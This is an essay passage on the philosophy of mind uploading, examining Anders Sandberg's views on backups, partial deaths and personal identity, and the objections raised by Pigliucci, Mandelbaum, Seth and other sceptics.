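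Live Science also considers a human emulation who volunteers for a painful and lethal experiment, knowing that scientists will restore her from a backup. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out. Sandberg observed that ideas about acceptable suffering and risk have changed over time, but the article leaves the question open. Restoring her from the backup would remove only the memory of the pain. If the experiment took two hours, somebody would suffer for two hours, and the woman who woke afterwards might approve partly because she couldn't remember the suffering.

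Copying also raises legal questions. In 1997 Sandberg proposed rules for copies' property and past crimes, but in 2014 he treated both matters as unsettled. He asked whether people could stuff ballot boxes with cheap copies of themselves, and whether inactive backups should have a share of the original's property. Suppose the woman in the clinic has £120,000. If she splits it equally with her upload, each gets £60,000. If four inactive backups also count, each share falls to £20,000, and the backups together own two-thirds of the money.

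### Six hours after a backup

Suppose now that the woman is 40 and the clinic's scan destroys her brain. At noon the technicians back up her finished upload and start running it. During the afternoon the upload calls its sister and decides to leave its job. At six, someone painlessly deletes the running upload.

Without the backup, the deletion destroys the scanned memories and character that the woman had built up over about 350,000 hours of life, the upload's six hours since noon, and whatever it would have gone on to do. If the technicians restore the backup at six, the upload loses only six hours of memory, less than 0.002 per cent of the total. It will have to be told about the telephone call from the sister, and may or may not decide again to leave the job. If the backup stays in storage, the memories up to noon are safe, but nobody is having experiences.

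How much an upload loses in a partial death depends on how much has happened to it since its last backup, which clock time can understate. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through 250 days in six hours, and in that time it might learn a language or fall in love.

Sandberg's judgement that such deaths seem less bad fits the six-hour case well, but it doesn't settle whether anyone has died. At noon, the upload can look forward to an evening as the restored upload, but at one minute to six it knows that the restored upload will remember nothing of its afternoon. Whether it should be afraid depends on a theory of identity, which Sandberg's remark about partial deaths doesn't provide. The conclusions that follow are not his.

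Under numerical identity, the restored upload either is or is not the one that ran until six. If a person is a particular running process, she is not, because one process ended and another began. The deleted upload has died, and the backup comforts only the sister. If a person is more like a program, which can stop and start again, the restored upload could be the same person with an afternoon missing. But suppose a technician starts the backup at one minute to six. For that minute there are two uploads in different states, so they cannot be numerically identical, and the deletion ends one of them for good. Waiting until one minute past six would apparently have saved her, but it is hard to believe that her survival depends on whether the technician starts the backup before or after the deletion.

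On a theory of psychological continuity, the restored upload clearly continues the upload as she was at noon, since it has all of her memories and got them from her. It is less clear that it continues the upload as she was at one minute to six. The case resembles amnesia, but a patient who forgets an afternoon may still carry its effects, such as a change of mood or a half-learned skill, whereas nothing in the restored upload comes from the afternoon. A theorist who requires each later state to grow out of the one before will say that the upload ends at six, while one who goes by how much of the memory and character remains will say that almost all of her survives. Both agree that nothing of her would survive without the backup.

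The backup matters most under branching identity. The upload as she was at noon has two branches, one that lasts until six and one that begins then. She survives through the second, though she loses the first. Without the backup, there would be only one branch, and she would die when it ended.

Defenders of this view appeal to brain surgery. People can survive with either hemisphere of the brain alone. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut most of the connections between the hemispheres, and some tests afterwards suggest that each half has its own stream of consciousness. Defenders argue that if either half alone would have continued the patient, it would be odd for the presence of the other half to prevent this, so the patient continues in both. The argument has some force against the rule that a person can never divide, but researchers and philosophers dispute whether these patients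 have two streams. Each hemisphere is also a surviving part of the original brain, whereas a restored upload need not share any matter with the deleted one.

The view also needs a rule for when one mind continues another. If consciousness continues in any later mind with at least half of the earlier mind's psychological structure, the restored upload continues even the upload as it was at 5:59 p.m., because it lacks only an afternoon. This rule seems too generous, since a backup several years old might also pass, which might not reassure someone about to lose those years. A stricter rule that applied only at the moment of copying would connect the noon upload to both branches, but would not determine whether the upload facing deletion continues in the restored one. Sandberg had accepted branching in 1997, but was more guarded in 2014, when he told Live Science that uploading offered an escape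 from mortality "assuming one agreed emulations were a continuation of one's identity".

### Identity as a guide

Sandberg suggested in 2015 that we might not need to settle such questions first. He was answering a written questionnaire from the Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez, and his answers appeared in *Looking to the future of technology and human being* (Sandberg and Diéguez 2020).

Diéguez had asked whether today's young people might live to become posthuman, meaning radically enhanced beyond present human limits. The question was not about uploading. Sandberg thought they had a fair chance, but he asked whether it makes sense to call a future being "my" posthuman self if technology has contributed more to its identity than I have. His answer was that "continuity does matter to some extent". A posthuman might remember its human life as we dimly remember early childhood, when we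 had little in common with the people we are now. He also suggested that personal identity "might be overrated as a guide", and that perhaps it matters more whether many future beings live "grand, meaningful lives" than whether any of them continue us.

This seems at odds with another answer in the same interview. Sandberg defended a right to change one's own body and mind, but said one could argue that some enhancements would turn a person into somebody new, and that these would "presumably be morally disallowed". If a grand life matters more than whose life it is, it isn't obvious why they should be disallowed. Perhaps the person who disappears has a moral claim that the new person's good life cannot override. In that case, identity still matters when deciding what we may do to people, even if it is a poor guide to what makes the future valuable.

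Derek Parfit's view sounds similar. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be both of them, because they are two people. But he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and he doesn't see how a second success could make the result as bad as death. He concludes that psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter in survival, not identity. These can hold between one person now and two people later. Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, adopts the same basic idea for a world of digital people and thinks it resolves most of the paradoxes.

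On Parfit's view, the upload at one minute to six doesn't need to work out whether the restored upload will be her. Nearly all the psychological connections will remain, so being deleted and then restored is not much worse than losing an afternoon. This agrees with Sandberg's judgement about partial deaths, but his remark to Diéguez makes a different claim. Parfit is explaining what a person has reason to care about in her own future, while Sandberg is comparing whole futures by the lives they contain. Someone who thought that only identity matters in survival could still agree with Sandberg's remark.

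The difference shows if a company deletes the upload at six, wipes the backup and uses the computer to run a stranger whose life will be just as good. On Parfit's view, nothing that mattered in the upload's survival is left. If we count only grand and meaningful lives, the future is no worse than if the company had restored the backup. Sandberg can object that continuity matters somewhat, but he doesn't tell Diéguez how much, and a slightly better life for the stranger might outweigh it. The principle of analogy gives him a firmer objection, because nobody may kill a biological woman to make room for someone who would enjoy life more.

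## Debates with sceptics, 2022 to 2026

Sandberg co-chaired the Foresight Institute's 2024 workshop on neurotechnology and brain emulation, where one of his talks was titled *Naysayers Are Your Unpaid Focus Group*. On 12 July 2025, the Institute of Art and Ideas released *Should we upload our consciousness to machines?*, an excerpt from a longer debate between Sandberg, the philosopher and evolutionary biologist Massimo Pigliucci, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, and Nadine Dijkstra, a neuroscientist who studies mental imagery. The debate was part of the HowTheLightGetsIn festival, whose announcement names only the other three speakers, so Sandberg may have joined late.

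The organisers asked whether uploading was "implausible tech marketing nonsense", whether digital immortality was worth pursuing at all costs, and whether silicon could replicate a mind if thought and consciousness are unobservable. The last question suggests a weak argument, because copying something doesn't require understanding it. A photocopier can reproduce a poem that nobody in the office has read, and Sandberg has long approached emulation by copying the brain's parts first and understanding them later. Unobservability becomes a problem afterwards, when someone has to check whether the experience was copied too.

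The institute's summary lists the topics, from the hard problem of consciousness (why physical processes should feel like anything) to cyber security, but does not identify who made which argument. Pigliucci had published his objections to uploading about a decade earlier.

*From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) reports that by January 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams of the nervous systems of a roundworm and a fruit fly, and could record from every neuron in some small animals. The main problem was turning such diagrams into working emulations.

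Koene was speaking at a workshop on the philosophy and ethics of brain emulation at the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. The Institute for Futures Studies, with which Sandberg was affiliated in 2024, was also involved in the event, but it is unclear whether he spoke there.

### Whether a simulated mind is a mind

Pigliucci's *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (2014) is a reply to Chalmers in the book that Damien Broderick co-edited. Among other things, Pigliucci disputes the belief that mathematicians have already proved that the mind is a computation. People who believe this usually cite the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what someone could calculate by following mechanical rules. Pigliucci (2013) had already explained on his blog, drawing on the philosopher Jack Copeland, that the thesis does not imply that a computer can simulate every physical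 system, including brains.

He is right that there is no proof, but Sandberg and Bostrom never claimed one. They listed computability among the roadmap's assumptions, and the case for it is empirical. One reader replied to Pigliucci that a computer could simulate every known physical law to any desired precision. If so, an uncomputable brain would require undiscovered physics.

Pigliucci also relies on Jerry Fodor, a founder of the computational theory of mind who later restricted it to specialised mental processes rather than general ones. The legal scholar John Danaher, in a 2014 commentary for IEET, calls this little more than an appeal to authority. Pigliucci also overlooks that an emulation would calculate the activity of neurons, much as a weather model calculates the movement of air. Air doesn't have to be doing calculations for the forecast to work, and likewise the woman's reasoning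 need not consist of rule-governed operations on symbols for the emulation to work.

Pigliucci's best-known argument compares consciousness to photosynthesis. Disagreeable Me's *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) quotes him telling the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that you can simulate every chemical reaction in photosynthesis and never get any sugar. He argues that the logical structure of the process is not enough, because photosynthesis needs particular chemicals. If consciousness is similar, a perfect simulation of a brain would not produce it.

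Functionalists deny that the cases are alike. SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014) replies that a simulated mind connected to machinery could produce real movement. Sugar is a substance, but a brain sends signals to the muscles, and a computer can send signals too. This is a good answer for behaviour. An upload with a robotic arm could sign a real cheque, so Pigliucci's argument does not undermine the roadmap's criterion of filling a social role.

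The robotic arm example doesn't establish the functionalism about experience that Sandberg still needs, since experience might be more like the sugar than the signal. Danaher, who leans towards functionalism, thinks Pigliucci has identified a real danger. Engineers can build a mechanical heart because everything a heart has to do is visible from the outside, but they can't check a mechanical brain in the same way.

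### How much biology to copy

Pigliucci's next argument is about materials. Neurons have to grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemicals, and he notes that few kinds of chemistry could support all this. Silicon might or might not work as well as carbon. Danaher reconstructs the argument as saying that a conscious upload is impossible because it would require us to know how to make a functional equivalent of the brain, and we don't. But not knowing how to do something doesn't make it impossible, though it is a reason to doubt that we will manage it soon.

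The argument is also a stronger objection to gradual replacement than to scan-and-copy. An artificial neuron among living ones would have to handle real neurotransmitters. In an emulation, the neighbouring neurons are software too, and a new synapse is a new entry in a table. Pigliucci can answer that a synapse in a table is no more a real synapse than sugar in a table is real sugar, but that answer relies on the first argument again.

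Eric Mandelbaum, who like Pigliucci teaches at the City University of New York, discusses the biology in much more detail and challenges the roadmap directly. He quotes Sandberg's 2013 remark that philosophy of mind seems to contain no convincing "knock-down arguments" against emulation, and agrees that there are none. He also sets aside the popular objection that a mind needs a body, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could easily add a virtual body and a few objects to interact with. His doubts concern the connectome, the map of connections between neurons.

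A connectome leaves out the neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond to one another. They can silence an entire circuit, and in the roundworm they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations, probably without altering any connections. Two people's brains could therefore have the same wiring while one person is calm and the other frantic, and the wiring alone would not be enough to determine which state to emulate.

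Mandelbaum concludes that functionalists must either look below the neuron for the properties that matter, a position he calls subneural functionalism, or consider the biological theory, on which consciousness depends on the particular machinery in our heads. If subneural functionalism is correct, emulation is much further away than its supporters think. The biological theory would mean that no conventional computer could run a conscious upload.

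Sandberg can accept the first option fairly easily, because he and Bostrom never assumed that the connectome would be enough. Most participants in their 2007 workshop thought that an emulation might have to track chemical concentrations. Mandelbaum also attributes to Sandberg a 50 per cent confidence that emulation will arrive by 2064, but the abstract of Sandberg (2014), *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, gives only "a significant chance" of arrival before that date "if WBE is feasible". It adds that early arrival is more likely if a coarse resolution is enough. A need for chemical detail would push the date back, which the model already allows for.

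How far this would set back emulation depends on how much detail an emulator has to store. If it has to store ten chemical concentrations for every connection as well as the connection's strength, the data grow elevenfold, which takes between three and four doublings of computer memory. Mandelbaum moves quickly from neuromodulators to the possibility of copying the brain molecule for molecule, which would be vastly harder and which his examples do not require. Measuring the chemicals may be a bigger obstacle than storing the data. Koene mentions methods that combine protein labels with optical microscopy, which might help.

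Some people who work on emulation share Mandelbaum's concern. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)*, a speaker at the Stockholm workshop argued that biological processes beyond the usual electrical activity may noticeably affect the computations behind experience. These processes take from milliseconds to years. A scan captures one moment, so the people building the emulation would have to know how the slow processes unfold. Otherwise, the upload might behave like the woman for a week and then start to behave differently.

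Wiring does seem to capture some behaviour. In *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, Hughes and Eisikovits mention an Eon Systems project in which a simulated fruit fly connectome, connected to a virtual body, simulates walking and grooming. But all healthy flies do this, and Mandelbaum is worried about traits that distinguish individuals, such as being patient or energetic. He asks whether a sluggish copy of an energetic person would really be her. On the roadmap's ladder, such a copy would fail before the question of identity came up, because it would not resemble her brain closely enough.

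Mandelbaum also argues that uploads without feelings would be useless. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads that feel nothing may have no desires, and thought without motivation is "a spinning wheel connected to nothing". This could be true of a model built from wiring alone, but not of a successful emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, which has to pass from state to state as the brain does. If the accountant would have answered the telephone, her upload must answer it too, whether or not it feels anything, or it has failed to emulate her behaviour.

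The second option is the real threat to Sandberg's hopes for a conscious upload. Mandelbaum doesn't endorse the biological theory, but he thinks it is one of the few serious theories available, and he reports an argument for it from the philosopher Ned Block. In a classic experiment, people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four and can report only three or four. But if a cue given after the letters disappear tells them which row to report, they can name three or four letters from any row. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but had access to only a few, so consciousness cannot be the same as availability for report or reasoning.

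A functionalist can reply that every letter was available until the limit on reporting took effect, since any row could have been cued. Even if Block is right, he has refuted only theories that define consciousness by access, and some other functional property might still explain the extra richness. Sandberg's assumption remains unproved, as it was before the experiment.

### Life as a requirement

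Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends a biological view of consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. According to the blog post *Is machine consciousness impossible?* (2026), he holds that it matters how the brain's structures carry out their computations, and what else those structures do.

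Besides passing on signals, neurons burn fuel, repair their membranes and get rid of waste. In Chalmers's replacement argument, a device that passes on the right signals counts as doing the neuron's job. Someone with Seth's view can deny this, because the job might include staying alive. A patient whose neurons were replaced could then behave normally throughout while losing something the devices didn't reproduce.

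An upload is hard to place on Seth's scale because it would be far more like a brain than a chatbot is, but it would not be alive. How Seth should judge it depends on why life matters to consciousness. If metabolism matters because of how it regulates the brain, an emulation can include it. Scale separation allows the cut-off to lie at the level of cell chemistry, and the simulated body could get hungry. If what matters is that something actually uses energy to keep itself alive, a simulated metabolism would not suffice, however detailed. Only this second view contradicts Sandberg's position, and defending it requires an argument that only actual life could produce experience.

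In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that consciousness can arise in several kinds of material. They assume that we are unlikely to occupy a special place in the universe. If intelligent species have evolved elsewhere, some of them probably have a different biochemistry, and it would be strange if only beings made like us had experiences. This argument counts against tying consciousness to the exact materials in human neurons, but Seth could accept it, since the aliens would also be alive. Pober and Schwitzgebel themselves disagree about whether it extends to computer chips, as Sandberg needs it to.

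Sandberg and Seth also differ about what to do in the meantime. Seth thinks it is a bad idea to create AI that is conscious or seems to be, and warns that we may "sell our minds too cheaply". An upload would seem conscious by design. Sandberg's view, which he calls the principle of analogy, is that people should give an upload the benefit of the doubt. He gave a short talk on the subject, *Whole Brain Emulation Ethics*, in 2024.

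Koene raised a problem for that principle at the Stockholm workshop, saying that researchers may have to discard imperfect emulations while selecting a model. If a team tries 500 versions of the woman's brain and keeps the best, the principle seems to require it to care for the other 499 as patients. If Seth is right, the team would not have that duty.

### What makes a process a mind

Sandberg returned to the nature of consciousness in a conversation with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, which the Lifeboat Foundation posted in March 2026 as *AI, Consciousness and the Cyborg Leviathan*. Its chapter list summarises the points they discussed without crediting them to either man. According to one summary, a mind, unlike a table, is a process with a causal organisation and a non-arbitrary boundary, sustained through time by feedback, control and internal continuity.

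The boundary matters because of an old objection to computational theories of mind, that what a physical system computes seems to depend on how it is interpreted. Made by Many's *On AI and the Question of Consciousness*, a summary of a panel with Sandberg, the computer scientist Mark Bishop and the political theorist Elke Schwarz, illustrates this with a logic gate, again without attributing the point to a speaker. Take a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, the circuit computes AND. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same circuit computes OR, because its output is low whenever either input is low. It would be odd if the woman's upload felt pain under one interpretation and not under another.

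Pigliucci describes a more extreme version, in which a bucket of water contains so many microscopic processes that some of them could match any program, at least for a time. He concludes that we learn nothing about the mind by calling it a computation.

The roadmap's definition of emulation provides an answer, although Sandberg and Bostrom did not offer it for this purpose. They allow a one-to-one relabelling of the brain's states, so swapping the labels on the voltages makes no difference. The update rule still has to match, which excludes the bucket. Someone could pair the bucket's states over the past minute with those of the woman's brain, but could not use the pairing to predict what would have happened if her telephone had rung. The upload, by contrast, would have answered it. So a functionalist can tie experience to causal structure, which exists whether or not anyone interprets it.

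In 1997, Sandberg agreed with Hans Moravec that one could find a mind in any object by interpreting it cleverly enough. If he now thinks that a mind needs a non-arbitrary boundary, he has to give up the earlier view.

He and Bach also discussed epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no effects. This view seems to undermine itself, because if it is true, a person's pain plays no part in her saying that her knee hurts, and philosophers' experiences play no part in what they write about experience. According to the chapter list, taking causation seriously also "pushes towards functionalism".

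This argument only partly supports functionalism, because a biological theorist can agree that experience has effects. Pain might be a biological process that makes the woman complain, while something painless makes her upload complain, just as combustion turns the wheels of a petrol car while an electric car moves equally well without it. To rule this out, a functionalist must show that pain is more like propulsion, which both cars have, than like combustion.

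Internal continuity also raises a difficulty about identity. A frozen brain has no feedback or control. If the process stops when the technicians freeze the woman's brain, and a computer later starts a similar one, it isn't obvious that the second process continues the first. The roadmap's near-drowning cases don't remove this difficulty, because in those cases the original brain restarts the process.

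### Copies that live different lives

On identity, Pigliucci uses Chalmers's argument against destructive scan-and-copy to conclude that the procedure is suicide. Danaher objects that this adds nothing to Chalmers, and that Pigliucci ignores gradual replacement, the case in which Chalmers was most hopeful about survival. The first objection does not show that the argument is wrong.

To resist Pigliucci's argument, Sandberg needs branching identity, which he accepted in 1997. On that view, the timing of the death matters. If the clinic wakes the woman, lets her have lunch and then kills her, it ends a branch that had its own experiences, whereas if the scan destroys her brain before she wakes, that branch never exists and her only branch continues. Pigliucci treats the end results as the same except for a dead original. A defender of branching can reply that only the first procedure ends a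 life that had already diverged. This doesn't prove that the woman survives the scan, and it will seem evasive to anyone who thinks she was only her living body.

The Chinese philosopher Wang Huaping combines the biological objection to uploading with the objection about copies. In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang argues that consciousness depends on energy-using processes in a particular physical system and cannot be transferred by copying an abstract structure. Wang adds that an upload's survival is worthless if it is not conscious, and that if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to the upload and not to the original person. Sandberg could accept the claim about an unconscious upload. The claim about a conscious one assumes that a conscious life has exactly one owner, which a believer in branching denies, so Wang still has to show that the earlier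 person cannot continue as both the original and the upload.

In 2026 Sandberg was still discussing the two questions he had argued about on the mailing list. The Institute of Art and Ideas introduced his talk *Copying consciousness* by asking what makes you "you" and whether a digital replica of your mind would be conscious. The Institute hedged on the second question, describing a replica that functions like the original and is "perhaps even experiencing the world". Thinking On Paper's April interview, *Anders Sandberg* (2026), covers what happens when copies of a person start to live different lives, and has a chapter on merging memories.

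Merging would change some of the earlier cases. If technicians could add the deleted upload's memories of the afternoon to the restored backup, the upload would remember telephoning its sister and would lose even less in a partial death. But merging is much harder technically than copying. To combine two copies that have spent a year apart, someone would have to know which synaptic changes carry which memories, and what to do where the two copies conflict.
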